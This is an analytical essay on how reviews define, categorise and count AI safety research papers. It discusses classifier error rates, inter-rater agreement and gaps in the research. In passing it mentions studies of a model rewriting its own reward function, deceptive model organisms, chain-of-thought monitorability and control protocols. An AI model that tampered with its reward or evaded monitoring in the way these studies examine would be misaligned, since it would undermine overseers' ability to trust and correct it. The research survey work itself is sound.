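A reviewer could count a paper as safety research if its main result helps an overseer judge how far to trust a model's written reasoning as evidence about its behaviour. The reviewer would exclude papers that use reasoning only to get higher scores. To apply the rule, the reviewer could ask whether the paper would still have its main finding if the model's accuracy had been the same in every experiment. If it would, the paper is probably about trust.

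The table does not account for the dates the reviews covered or the question of credit. The placements are inferred from the published definitions, except for Delaney and colleagues' placement of the first paper, which they discuss under "honest AI".

| Work | IAPS review | SSRC review | Silva and Oduro | Proposed rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altered reasoning (Lanham and colleagues) | Honest AI | Interpretability, alignment or testing, if it passes the filter | Safety or reliability | In |
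| Planted hints (Anthropic, 2025) | Honest AI | Interpretability, alignment or testing | Safety or reliability | In |
| Legibility and coverage (Emmons and colleagues) | Honest AI or safety evaluations | Testing or interpretability | Safety | In |
| *Let's Verify Step by Step* (OpenAI, 2023) | Human feedback | Alignment | Safety, as oversight, or general machine learning | Out, recorded as dual-use |

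The DiffusionGemma study also counts as safety research, because it examines whether a different kind of model can still be monitored. The results in *Beam Model Technical Report* come from running somebody else's tests on a new product, so they fit better in a separate column for safety practice. Measuring how much shorter reasoning impairs monitoring would be safety research, but a paper that only found a more efficient way to shorten reasoning would be capabilities research.

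The rule doesn't settle what to do with papers that train models to reason more faithfully. *LIFT* (2025) is one. It replaces a step in the model's reasoning with a counterfactual statement and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes:

log *p*(answer | question, original reasoning) − log *p*(answer | question, altered reasoning).

A large drop means that the answer depended on that step, and *LIFT* fine-tunes the model to strengthen such dependence. The fine-tuning could make the stated reasoning better evidence of how the model reached its answer, or it could just make the model better at using the reasoning it writes. Even strong dependence wouldn't show that the model had mentioned every influence on its answer. A reviewer would have to check whether the paper's main result is about how far the reasoning can be trusted or how accurate the answers are.

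Anwar and colleagues' paper is closer to safety research. They trained the shortened model to make its reasoning more informative about its output, which recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on science questions and kept 80% of the savings in length. They measured accuracy mainly to check that the training had done no damage. It is unclear whether training reasoning to score well as evidence makes it better evidence. In two of their other experiments, answers came to depend more on the reasoning and agree with it more often. On three safety benchmarks, the reasoning became more consistent with the answers, but the answers didn't depend on it more. It would be reasonable to include the paper as borderline, since a safety study doesn't have to succeed to count.

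*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) is harder to classify because it measures whether reasoning can be trusted but studies capabilities training. It treats monitorability as a by-product of a standard method for making models more capable, training them on problems with checkable answers, and tests for it with planted hints in mathematics, code and science. Ren and colleagues' definition would exclude the paper from safety research because the benefit comes with ordinary progress. A reviewer who judges papers by their main result could still include it, because overseers need to know which kinds of training leave reasoning readable.

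## Sorting papers into categories and checking the labels

After deciding that a paper counts as safety research, a reviewer has to assign it a category. The IAPS and SSRC reviews have 11 and eight categories, and the conference tracker has 17. These categories overlap less than you would expect from their names. Assigning papers to them also introduces errors, which few reviewers have measured.

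### Three schemes side by side

The table lists Delaney and colleagues' categories from the IAPS review with the closest matches in the other two schemes. The matches for Strauss and colleagues follow their published definitions, while those for the tracker rely mostly on category names. Numbers in brackets are paper counts.

| IAPS review | SSRC review | Conference tracker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enhancing human feedback (31) | Alignment | Alignment training (457), scalable oversight (164) |
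| Mechanistic interpretability (19) | Interpretability and transparency | Interpretability (657) |
| Robustness (10) | Testing and evaluation, or privacy and security | Adversarial robustness (298), red-teaming (286), safeguards (199) |
| Safety evaluations (9) | Testing and evaluation | Dangerous-capability evaluations (55), biorisk (3) |
| Power-seeking tendencies (3) | Alignment | No clear match |
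| Honest AI (3) | Mostly alignment | Scheming and deception (34) |
| Safety by design (2) | No clear match | Agent foundations (27) |
| Unlearning (2) | Privacy and security | No clear match |
| Model organisms (1) | Alignment | Model organisms (5) |
| Multi-agent safety (0) | Multi-agent and agentic safety | Multi-agent safety (45) |
| Controlling untrusted AIs (0) | No clear match | Control (9), monitoring (53) |
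| No equivalent | Ethics and bias, policy and governance, post-deployment risks | Policy and governance (26), strategy and forecasting (8), AI welfare (2) |

No category matches exactly across all three. Interpretability comes close, but Delaney and colleagues count only mechanistic work, while Strauss and colleagues include anything that makes AI systems more understandable. Multi-agent safety has almost the same name in all three, but the SSRC version also covers a single agent acting alone, so a paper about one coding assistant that deletes files could go there.

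Four of the IAPS categories fall mainly under alignment in the SSRC scheme. They hold 38 of the 80 IAPS papers, so sorting by the SSRC definitions could put almost half the papers under alignment. Strauss and colleagues report that corporate research concentrates on alignment, but some of that concentration must come from the breadth of their alignment category.

### Methods, risks and stages

The schemes are hard to match partly because some categories describe a research method and others describe a danger or a desirable property. The SSRC scheme also has two categories tied to a stage of deployment.

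| What the category describes | IAPS review | SSRC review | Conference tracker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A method | Human feedback, interpretability, evaluations, unlearning, model organisms, control, safety by design | Testing and evaluation, interpretability | Interpretability, alignment training, red-teaming, oversight, evaluations, monitoring, safeguards, control, model organisms |
| A risk or property | Robustness, power-seeking, honesty | Ethics and bias, privacy and security | Adversarial robustness, scheming and deception, biorisk |
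| A stage | None | Alignment (marked "pre-deployment"), post-deployment risks | None |
| A setting or field of study | Multi-agent safety | Multi-agent and agentic safety, policy | Multi-agent safety, agent foundations, policy, strategy, AI welfare |

One paper can involve a method, a risk and a stage, so a scheme that mixes them may offer several correct categories. In the tracker, a paper testing whether a model can help someone make a dangerous virus could go under dangerous-capability evaluations because of its method or biorisk because of its subject. The tracker has 55 papers under dangerous-capability evaluations and three under biorisk, but some of the 55 may also deal with biology.

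For example, the 2024 paper by Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, in which a model tried to rewrite its own reward function, can reasonably be described in four ways. Delaney and colleagues discuss it under power-seeking and note the overlap with model organisms. Strauss and colleagues list it among papers on sycophancy, because the paper treats flattery as one way of gaming a badly specified goal. Their alignment category also explicitly includes reward hacking.

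Red-teaming and adversarial robustness research can be just as hard to separate. Red-teaming looks for attacks that work and robustness research tries to make them fail, but a paper can easily do both. The tracker has 286 papers on red-teaming and 298 on robustness, while Silva and Oduro, using the same category names, have 422 and 127. The two categories together make up 25% of the safety papers in each project. The projects cover different conferences and years, which may explain part of the difference in the split, but I would trust the combined share more than the count for either category.

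Adding a category can also take papers out of existing ones. Silva and Oduro keep all 17 of the tracker's category names and add two, one for evaluations of harm and trustworthiness (91 papers) and one for auditing (13 papers). They put only 11 papers under dangerous-capability evaluations, compared with 55 in the tracker. Some of the difference is because the tracker includes 2026, but some of the tracker's 55 papers would probably fit one of the new categories.

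Broad headings can also mislead readers. Silva and Oduro combine their 19 categories into seven groups, and all 398 papers in the group called "Capability Control & Unlearning" are about alignment training. Someone who read only the group names would conclude that 18% of safety papers were about restricting or removing what models can do.

### Where the sycophancy papers went

The language model that sorted the SSRC papers put several papers on sycophancy and persuasion under alignment or other categories, even though the definition of the post-deployment risks category lists both subjects.

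The model's label is defensible. Sharma and colleagues, for example, link sycophancy to human feedback, which sounds like alignment research. They also studied the behaviour in experiments, whereas the post-deployment category covers products on the market. But sycophancy matters largely because of how it affects people who use those products. Since each paper gets only one label, that label has to reflect either the cause of the problem or its consequences.

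Strauss and colleagues counted these papers again in a separate table to make them visible. They searched the titles and abstracts of all their generative AI papers for words such as "sycophancy", "addictive", "persuasive" and "reward-hacking". After adjusting for authorship, they found six company papers and 16 university papers. A paper can appear both in this count and under alignment.

The second count also has a weakness, since only 38% of the papers in it had qualified as safety research. The classifier may have wrongly rejected some of the others, or they may have used words like "persuasive" in an unrelated sense. Someone would have to read them to find out.

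### Allowing several labels

Silva and Oduro use a more flexible system, in which each paper gets one main category, a second if needed, and any number of labels for its methods and evidence. They count papers only by main category, so the totals miss some of the work on each topic. About 820 of their 2,182 safety papers analyse the inside of a model, but only 761 have interpretability as their main category, so at least 59 of these papers are counted elsewhere. Similarly, about 467 papers design attacks, but only 422 are counted under red-teaming.

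When a paper has several labels, the reviewer must decide how to count it. A paper on testing models for deception could count once under evaluation and once under deception. This method is better for finding neglected subjects because it shows whether anyone is working on deception, but the category totals add up to more than the number of papers. Counting the paper as half in each category keeps the total right, so it is better for showing how a lab divides its output, but it makes a subject look smaller if researchers usually study it alongside something else.

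Extra labels also create more chances for error, and a generous labeller could attach "robustness" to almost any paper. Separate columns for method, risk and stage, with one answer in each, would be tidier. The entry for Sharma and colleagues' paper might then read "evaluation", "sycophancy" and "before release". A reader could count all the papers on sycophancy, whatever methods they used.

### How the reviews assigned labels

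Delaney and colleagues' report says that they sorted their papers by hand, then used a language model to check the categories and changed some as a result. On LessWrong, however, Delaney said that GPT-4o assigned the categories and the authors then reviewed them. The order matters because people who see a suggested answer first may be inclined to accept it.

Conmy, the DeepMind interpretability researcher, found two papers that the model had wrongly labelled as mechanistic interpretability. Delaney replied that the authors had already corrected both, moving the one on how to identify agents to safety by design and the one on prover-verifier games to human feedback. The human review therefore caught some of the model's mistakes, though the report doesn't include a count.

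In the SSRC review, a language model judged whether the papers that passed the keyword filter were safety research and sorted them into categories. It gave a reason for each category, but Strauss and colleagues don't report checking its decisions against a person's. They also name different OpenAI models in different places: o3-mini for both tasks in the main text, GPT-4o mini for the categories in a figure caption, and o4-mini for the safety decision in an appendix. Someone trying to repeat the work wouldn't know which to use. The final dataset also lacks abstracts for 92 papers, so the model presumably had only their titles.

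Finke used only titles for the whole count. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) provides some evidence that titles can mislead. Toner and Acharya labelled groups of papers linked by citations instead of individual papers. They read 20 to 30 titles from each of 42 groups and kept 13 groups that seemed to be about safety. They then read titles and abstracts from a random sample of each group and found that only 12% to 28% of the papers in five of the 13 were relevant. The titles had come from prominent papers, though, so those papers may have been untypical of their groups rather than misleadingly titled.

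Labelling groups can find papers that use unfamiliar terms, as long as they cite the right work, but it also brings in irrelevant papers. Toner and Acharya's eight final groups contain 15,197 papers, of which about 12,700 are relevant by their own estimates. One of those estimates is uncertain because they put the relevant share of a group of 1,352 papers on learning from people at 81% in one table and 56% in another, a difference of about 340 papers.

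The conference tracker's makers gave their model each paper's title and abstract and published its reasoning for every paper, so individual labels are easy to challenge. But that reasoning may not reflect how the model chose the label, so a sensible explanation is weak evidence that the model applies the rule consistently. The makers say they revised their instructions repeatedly to get fair results, but their summary gives no error rate.

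Reviewers also need a rule for doubtful cases. Silva and Oduro told their model to keep doubtful papers at the first stage, because a second stage could still remove them. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a research project at Georgetown University, instead told its staff to assume that an article was not safety research if its argument or its relevance to AI was unclear. Two reviewers with identical definitions could get quite different totals depending on which rule they followed.

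### How often two labellers agree

The simplest check is to have two people or models label the same papers independently. For example, two coders might each label the same 100 papers.

| | Second coder: safety | Second coder: not safety | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First coder: safety | 20 | 12 | 32 |
| First coder: not safety | 8 | 60 | 68 |
| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |

They agree on 80 of the 100 papers. But they would have agreed on many papers even if they had labelled at random, because both call most papers "not safety". Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ:

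κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

The chance that both would say "safety" at random is 0.32 × 0.28, or about 0.09. The chance that both would say "not safety" is 0.68 × 0.72, or about 0.49. These sum to *p*ₑ ≈ 0.58, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, 1 means perfect agreement, and 0.52 is conventionally considered moderate.

One coder labeled 32 papers as safety research and the other labeled 28, but they agreed on only 20 of the 40 papers that at least one of them labeled safety. Two reviews can therefore report nearly the same number of safety papers while disagreeing about which papers those are.

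Silva and Oduro checked their labels by running a second language model, from a different developer, on samples of papers. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper at the first stage, with a kappa of 0.89. They agreed 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was more than a side note in a paper, but kappa was only 0.46.

Kappa was low partly because 77% of the papers passed this second test, so the models would often have agreed by chance. Gwet's AC1, a measure less sensitive to lopsided answers, was 0.79. Still, the published figures imply that the second model would have passed roughly nine papers in ten, which would have made the final set of safety and ethics papers noticeably larger. One author reviewed 34 of these disagreements and sided with the original model in 29.

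The models also agreed well on broad subject groups, with a kappa of 0.83. This probably overstates their agreement, because the second model already knew whether the first had classed a paper as safety or ethics, which ruled out half the groups. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that only one person reviewed the disagreements, so there is no measure of agreement between people, and that nobody checked for papers that both models had mislabelled in the same way.

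People can find the task difficult too. In 2021, for the RAFT benchmark, Alex and colleagues asked crowd workers to label 100 papers under Riedel and Deibel's motive-based rule. The workers had the full instructions and 50 labelled examples, and each paper got the most common label among five workers. Their labels scored 0.609 on F1, which combines precision (the share of papers marked as safety that are safety papers) with recall (the share of safety papers found). RAFT averages F1 over the two possible labels. GPT-3 scored 0.656, but with only 100 papers, the difference could be due to chance.

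Always giving the more common answer scored 0.344, which implies that the two answers were almost equally common. Random guessing would then have scored about 0.5, so the workers did only modestly better than chance. Answers collected the same way scored 0.897 on spotting complaints in tweets. Alex and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the expertise the safety task requires. The compilers' own labels also contained mistakes, so some of the workers' answers that were marked wrong may have been right.

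GPT-3 is long out of date, but its result without labelled examples is still useful to reviewers. With only written rules, it scored 0.362, barely better than giving the same answer every time, so the rules alone were not enough for it to identify the boundary between categories.

Researchers with relevant knowledge also disagree. ETO's *Documentation* reports that pairs of researchers who labelled the same 256 articles agreed on 75% of them, but it doesn't give a kappa. If both members of each pair labelled about 31% of the articles as safety research, which is roughly the share in ETO's later test of its classifier, kappa would be about 0.42.

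### How ETO built its classifier

Most of the projects that used a model to label papers prompted a general-purpose language model. ETO instead trained a dedicated classifier, using a method called weak supervision.

1. Staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles that might be relevant and marked each one as safety research or not.
2. The team wrote 83 rough rules for guessing the answer. Of these, 69 looked for certain words, places of publication or dates, and 14 used groups of articles with similar wording. ETO kept rules that were right at least 74% of the time when they marked an article.
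3. Software combined the rules' guesses into provisional labels for a larger set of articles, including ones that nobody had read.
4. The team trained the final classifier on the provisional labels and tested it on articles that staff had marked.

Using rules to assign provisional labels lets a small team label far more training examples than it could read, but the classifier may learn the rules' biases. Because some rules used the publication date, a recent article may have been more likely to get a provisional safety label than an older one with the same content. If the classifier learned that pattern, it would exaggerate the field's growth, which ETO puts at 312% between 2018 and 2023. It is unclear from the published description whether this happened.

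### Errors when safety papers are rare

A classifier can label nearly every paper correctly and still produce a poor list of safety papers. Suppose 400 of 10,000 papers are safety research, and the classifier finds 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly rejects 98% of the rest (its specificity).

| | Marked as safety | Marked as not safety | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Really safety | 360 | 40 | 400 |
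| Really not safety | 192 | 9,408 | 9,600 |
| Total | 552 | 9,448 | 10,000 |

The classifier labels almost 98% of the papers correctly. But it labels 552 papers as safety research when there are only 400, and 192 of those 552, about 35%, are not safety research. Other papers outnumber safety papers 24 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many mistakes.

If the reviewer knows both error rates, they can correct the total:

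true share = (reported share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate).

The false positive rate is the share of other papers wrongly marked as safety, here 2%. If 5.52% of all papers are marked as safety, and 90% of the actual safety papers are marked correctly, the true share is (5.52% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) = 4%. The formula corrects the total but doesn't show which papers are mislabeled, so those papers stay in the wrong category.

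A classifier can also distort a trend even if its error rates stay constant. If only 30 of 10,000 papers in an earlier year were about safety, the same classifier would label about 226 as safety papers, most of them wrongly. The true number would have grown 13-fold by the later year, but the reported number only about 2.4-fold.

The conference tracker can't have been that inaccurate in its early years. It marked only nine of 2,701 papers from 2019 as safety, so even if all nine were mistakes, its false positive rate was at most about 0.33%. At that rate, the classifier in the example would have reported 392 papers, about 8% of them wrongly. Later papers are probably harder to classify because many more of them deal with chatbots and harmful outputs without being mainly about safety.

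ETO's published test results are harder to interpret. The classifier had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%, so about 27% of the test articles it marked as safety were not safety research. Combined with the other scores ETO reports, these figures imply that about 31% of the test articles were safety research and that the classifier wrongly marked about 13% of the rest. At that error rate, it would mark at least 13% of all AI research as safety, but ETO puts safety's share at about 2%.

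The test articles must therefore have been harder to classify than ordinary ones, which makes sense because ETO chose many of them for their possible relevance. As a result, the test can't show what proportion of the roughly 45,000 articles in ETO's count were wrongly included, which could be higher or lower than 27%. ETO warns that the classifier produces false positives and that its figures are estimates.

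A reviewer can get a better answer by checking a random sample of the papers the classifier marked as safety. In the worked example, 200 of these would contain about 70 mistakes, which is plenty for estimating the error rate. A random 200 of the rejected papers would contain fewer than one missed safety paper on average, so a better way to find missed papers is to read those the classifier rejected with the least confidence, or those that passed a keyword filter before the model rejected them.

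## How the rules change the apparent gaps

A coding fault kept 19 papers out of the first version of the IAPS review by Delaney and colleagues, who finalised a corrected version on 25 September 2024. The definitions, companies and period stayed the same, so the differences between the two versions come from the missing papers and show how much the findings depended on a complete search.

| Area | First version | Corrected version |
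| --- | --- | --- |
| Enhancing human feedback | 21 (34%) | 31 (39%) |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 17 (28%) | 19 (24%) |
| Robustness | 8 (13%) | 10 (13%) |
| Safety evaluations | 7 (11%) | 9 (11%) |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 (5%) | 3 (4%) |
| Honest AI | 2 (3%) | 3 (4%) |
| Safety by design | 2 (3%) | 2 (3%) |
| Unlearning | 0 | 2 (3%) |
| Model organisms | 1 (2%) | 1 (1%) |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0 |
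| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 61 | 80 |

The fault only affected papers from arXiv, so some areas lost a larger share of their papers than others. Human feedback lost almost a third of its papers, but interpretability lost only two of 19, probably because Anthropic's website linked to most of them. The ranking of the four largest areas didn't change.

In the corrected text, Anthropic has 12 of 17 interpretability papers, but the category now holds 19. The 17 is the total from the first version. Anthropic's share of the 19 is between 63% and 74%, depending on how many of the two added papers it wrote.

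The biggest change was in unlearning, which went from no papers to two. But the same three areas appear in both versions as likely to progress slowly without outside money: model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design.

### Why the list of neglected areas stayed the same

In the corrected version, seven areas have three papers or fewer. Delaney and colleagues put three of them on their list and expect companies to do somewhat more work on the other four. They based this division on their view of companies' incentives, which the missing papers didn't affect. Unlearning was never on the list, even when it had no papers, and companies have fairly obvious reasons to pursue it, such as complying with privacy law.

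This makes the list robust to a faulty search, but someone with a different view of the incentives could produce a different list from the same papers. The clearest example is control, which aims to keep a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned. Control had no papers in either version, and a commenter in the forum discussion of the review by Delaney and colleagues asked why it wasn't on the list. According to the review's own analysis, companies have little reason to work on control. It has limited publicity value, Delaney and colleagues knew of no regulation that required it, and it wouldn't make products more useful except by allowing companies to deploy models they couldn't otherwise trust.

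The review leaves control off the list because nothing about it conflicts with companies' incentives, so they would probably take it up if outside researchers showed that it worked. That may be right, but multi-agent safety, which is on the list, has a stronger commercial case by the review's own account, because companies are selling agents that will have to cooperate with one another. A reader could reasonably list control instead of multi-agent safety.

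Delaney and colleagues think companies may avoid research on model organisms because evidence of deceptive models could bring regulation. The same commenter questioned this reasoning, pointing out that if researchers tried to build such models and found it hard, that would be evidence that alignment is easier than feared and would weaken the case for regulation. So a company's incentive to do this research depends on what it expects to find.

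### Stricter rules cannot fill an empty category

A stricter inclusion rule removes papers. This changes the areas' shares of the total, but an area that had no papers still has none. The table shows the IAPS results recalculated under three stricter rules.

Of the human feedback papers, the first rule keeps only those about supervising work that people can't fully check. Nobody has counted these, so the table uses eight of the 31, an estimate based on the conference tracker's split between oversight and alignment training. The second rule excludes all human feedback papers. The third also excludes interpretability and evaluations, as a reviewer might if they distrusted every area that could benefit capabilities.

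| Area | All 80 papers | Oversight papers only (57) | No human feedback (49) | No human feedback, interpretability or evaluations (21) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human feedback | 39% | 14% | – | – |
| Interpretability | 24% | 33% | 39% | – |
| Robustness | 13% | 18% | 20% | 48% |
| Safety evaluations | 11% | 16% | 18% | – |
| Power-seeking | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% |
| Honest AI | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% |
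| Safety by design | 3% | 4% | 4% | 10% |
| Unlearning | 3% | 4% | 4% | 10% |
| Model organisms | 1% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Control | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The inclusion rule affects the top-ranked areas most. If only oversight papers count, human feedback falls from first place to fourth. If no human feedback papers count, interpretability moves into first place with 39%, the same share human feedback had before. A finding that labs concentrate on human feedback would therefore reflect the inclusion rule as much as the labs' research.

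Percentages can also make a neglected area look better studied. Honest AI has three papers under every rule, but its share rises from 4% to 14% as the reviewer excludes other papers. A funder who saw only the last column might conclude that honesty gets a fair amount of attention.

### The multi-agent papers that the search missed

A wider search can fill an empty category. To illustrate DeepMind's work on how AI systems interact, Delaney and colleagues cite five works that aren't in their dataset. One of these, the original version of the Melting Pot cooperation tests, dates from 2021, which is outside the review's period, so changing the search rules wouldn't add it.

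The other four date from 2022 or 2023. The title search missed *Melting Pot 2.0*, by Agapiou and colleagues, because its title contains none of the expected words. Gemp and colleagues described how a DeepMind team develops and tests agents in multi-agent settings. Du and colleagues reviewed research on cooperation, and Vinitsky and colleagues studied norms. The review says DeepMind employees contributed to the last two, which suggests that the first authors worked elsewhere.

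| Papers added | Multi-agent papers | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 of 80 | 0% |
| *Melting Pot 2.0* | 1 of 81 | 1.2% |
| Also Gemp and colleagues, apparently led by DeepMind | 2 of 82 | 2.4% |
| Also Du and colleagues, and Vinitsky and colleagues | 4 of 84 | 4.8% |

If all four papers are counted, multi-agent safety overtakes power-seeking and honest AI to become the fifth-largest of the 11 areas. If only the two that DeepMind seems to have led are counted, it ties with unlearning and safety by design. Counting only those two is fairer, because the others would qualify only under a looser authorship rule, which the reviewer would then have to apply to every area. That could add many papers on other subjects and reduce multi-agent safety's share again.

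Even a count of two may be too high. Delaney and colleagues note that DeepMind's multi-agent team doesn't describe its work in terms of safety or large-scale risks, so a reviewer who required safety to be a paper's main result might keep only *Melting Pot 2.0*, or nothing. Readers can't conclude from the count of zero that the labs ignore the subject. DeepMind has a team working on multi-agent systems, and when the review came out, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Allan Dafoe of DeepMind sat on the board of a foundation that funds research on cooperation between AI systems.

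### How much one paper can matter

Delaney and colleagues discuss the reward-tampering paper by Denison and colleagues under power-seeking. Moving it to model organisms would raise that category from one paper to two and lower power-seeking from three to two. Model organisms, one of the three areas on the neglected list, would then have as many papers as power-seeking, which isn't on the list.

The count for safety by design depends just as much on a single judgement. If Delaney and colleagues had accepted GPT-4o's label for the paper on how to identify agents, safety by design would have dropped from two papers to one, and interpretability would have risen from 19 to 20.

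With numbers this small, chance also plays a part. Suppose that labs' papers on a subject come out at random, with an average of *λ* in a period as long as the review's. The probability of seeing none is then

*P*(0) = e^(−*λ*).

If *λ* is 3, the probability of finding no papers is 5%. An area that normally produces three papers could therefore have none now and then, and one that normally produces one or two would have none quite often. So funders can learn very little from the order of the seven smallest areas, with between zero and three papers each, about which one labs will neglect most in the next few years. The review tried to find every paper instead of drawing a sample, which makes the count a better record of the past, but funders want to use it as a forecast, and future counts will still vary by chance.

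The conference tracker gives a rough benchmark for how rare these subjects are. Multi-agent safety accounts for 45 of its 2,328 safety papers, or 1.9%. If labs worked on the subject at the same rate, a set of 80 papers would include about 1.5 on average and none about 21% of the time. The comparison is loose because the tracker's papers are mostly newer, but finding no lab papers is consistent with labs working on the subject no less than the rest of the field.

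The benchmark for control is even lower, at nine papers, or 0.4%. Delaney and colleagues knew of only one paper anywhere that was presented as control research, by Greenblatt and colleagues, so it is unsurprising that the category was empty at three companies. Some control work may also have existed under another name. One of that paper's methods, in which a weaker model screens a stronger model's code, closely resembles earlier work on models that help people evaluate other models. A reviewer could have moved a few such papers from the human feedback category to control.

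A low benchmark isn't a reason to dismiss the gap, because a funder may want to support a subject that everybody neglects. But a subject that the labs neglect calls for a different response from one that is new, because companies may take up a new subject by themselves within a year or two.

### The 4% finding

Strauss and colleagues identify gaps differently. To measure attention to high-risk uses of AI, they searched the titles and abstracts of all the generative AI papers in their sample for words from eight lists. After adjusting for authorship, they found 67 matching company papers and 217 matching university papers, which they report as 4% and 6% of each group's output. The table shows the share for each list, and its last column shows the percentage of matching papers that also passed the review's test for safety research.

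| List | Company papers | University papers | Also counted as safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) | 26% |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) | 38% |
| Accuracy | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) | 55% |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) | 18% |
| Disclosure | 7 (0.5%) | 15 (0.4%) | 85% |
| Behavioural | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) | 38% |
| Commercial | 5 (0.3%) | 16 (0.4%) | 28% |
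| Copyright | 2 (0.1%) | 3 (0.1%) | 94% |

The columns add up to slightly more than 67 and 217, presumably because a few papers matched two lists.

Companies lag mainly in medicine and misinformation, where their share is little more than a third of the universities', and to a lesser extent in finance. The two groups are about level on disclosure, behaviour and copyright, and on accuracy, which covers invented facts and coding errors, the companies' share is twice the universities'. Strauss and colleagues say universities publish three or five times as many papers on medicine and misinformation as companies do, which understates their result. In their own table, the ratio is nearly six to one for medicine and nearly seven to one for misinformation.

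The lists are crude. The medical list includes "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so it could miss an abstract about diagnosing patients that used none of the listed words. The finance list contains "finance" and "financial", which would match a paper on predicting share prices as easily as one on the dangers of automated advice. Since only 18% of the finance papers passed the safety test, most of them probably weren't about risk. The 4% therefore omits some relevant papers and includes many that only apply AI to a sensitive field, so it is neither a minimum nor a maximum.

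The choice of denominator matters more. Strauss and colleagues divide by all 1,527 of the companies' generative AI papers, most of which are about making models work. To estimate how much of the companies' safety research deals with these subjects, a reviewer could multiply each count by the percentage in the last column, which leaves about 32 papers in total. Dividing by the companies' 255 safety papers gives about 12%. The same calculation for universities gives 82 of 438 papers, or 19%. Both figures assume that a matching paper was equally likely to pass the safety test whether it came from a company or a university.

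So the companies' attention to high-risk uses could be 4% (matching papers as a share of all papers), 2% (matching safety papers as a share of all papers) or 12% (matching safety papers as a share of all safety papers). The last figure is the most relevant to a claim about priorities in safety research. It makes the neglect sound much less severe, but the universities' lead is worth keeping in the finding because it stays almost the same, with their share about one and a half times the companies'.

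Strauss and colleagues also claim that research on ethics and bias now gets attention "only" from universities. Elsewhere in the review, they make the weaker claim that such research is far more prominent in academia. The weaker wording is safer because their chart of paper counts omits the number for any category with fewer than ten papers, so a company could have published nine papers on bias without a number appearing there.

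### Ranking by papers or by citations

Counting papers gives a minor technical note the same weight as a landmark result. Citations are the easiest way to give important papers more weight, and using them changes the companies' ranking considerably. These are Strauss and colleagues' figures for all generative AI research, adjusted for authorship.

| Company | Citations per paper | Total citations | Papers |
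| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 278 | 17,709 | 64 |
| Meta | 196 | 12,584 | 64 |
| Anthropic | 131 | 8,127 | 62 |
| Google DeepMind | 72 | 69,453 | 969 |
| Microsoft | 32 | 11,973 | 369 |

Microsoft is second by number of papers and last by citations per paper. Anthropic is last by number of papers and by total citations. In safety research alone, Google DeepMind publishes the most papers, but Anthropic and OpenAI rank above it by citations. Depending on the measure, either Anthropic or Google DeepMind could be presented as the leading source of safety research.

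Totals like these can depend on a single paper. Adding the missing citations for OpenAI's paper on following instructions would move the company past Stanford into second place among all 11 institutions.

Citations also reflect who wrote a paper. When Strauss and colleagues controlled for topic, company papers had about a 9% chance of being among the most-cited 1%, compared with 2% or less for university papers. Company papers may be better on average, since companies have more computing power and can hire well. But researchers also cite a company's paper because they used the model it describes, and those citations are little evidence of the paper's contribution to safety.

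Citation totals are worse than paper counts for finding gaps. One highly cited paper can make an area with few papers look well studied. The nine company papers that matched the finance list have 1,748 citations in total, a third of all citations for companies in the eight high-risk areas, even though few finance papers are about safety. Accuracy was the companies' largest high-risk area by number of papers, with 24, but it ranks third by citations, behind finance and medicine. Citations understate work on new subjects the most, because those papers have had little time to be cited.

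### Scoring papers for quality

Expert scores would avoid some of these problems. Stein-Perlman, whose list the Future of Life Institute used, collected frontier companies' papers from 2023 and 2024 that were relevant to extreme risks. Stein-Perlman planned to have safety researchers score each paper so that people could compare the companies' output adjusted for quality, but gave up mainly because finding willing scorers seemed too hard.

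The list was partly based on the IAPS dataset but was stricter about what counted, and it included work that never became a paper. Stein-Perlman himself called it unreliable and said it treated borderline papers inconsistently. It also mostly ignored collaborations between companies and outside researchers.

Even perfect scores wouldn't settle what a company deserves credit for. Stein-Perlman thought most of the credit for a good paper should go to the researchers. A company helps by paying them and giving them access to powerful models, and it does harm if it makes them publish less. A high score might then mainly show that good researchers want to work at the company. A small company should also get more credit than a large one for the same output, but outsiders can't easily measure the size of a company's research staff.

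In the discussion of the review by Delaney and colleagues, one commenter suggested that research from outside the labs had probably contributed more to safety in total, once weighted by quality. This is plausible, but nobody could check it without quality scores.

A smaller exercise would be enough to test the gaps. The IAPS areas with one to three papers contain only 11 papers in total. Three experts could each read all 11, making 33 readings, and judge whether each paper made real progress on its subject. If they found the single paper on model organisms excellent and the three on honesty forgettable, a funder would learn more from that than from the counts. The experts would still need to look at a few papers from the larger areas for comparison.

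The Future of Life Institute's index is a poor substitute because it grades companies, not research areas. Many of its questions also have nothing to do with publications. The institute's *FLI Index 2025 Winter Anthropic* (2025), which contains Anthropic's answers to an earlier survey, covers topics such as how staff can report safety concerns and how the company investigates them. A company could improve its grade by answering such questions well without publishing any papers on a neglected subject.

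### Measuring compute instead of papers

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that safety work took about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. It estimated that research and development led by AI systems took about 12%. The two shares could overlap, since an AI system can do safety research.

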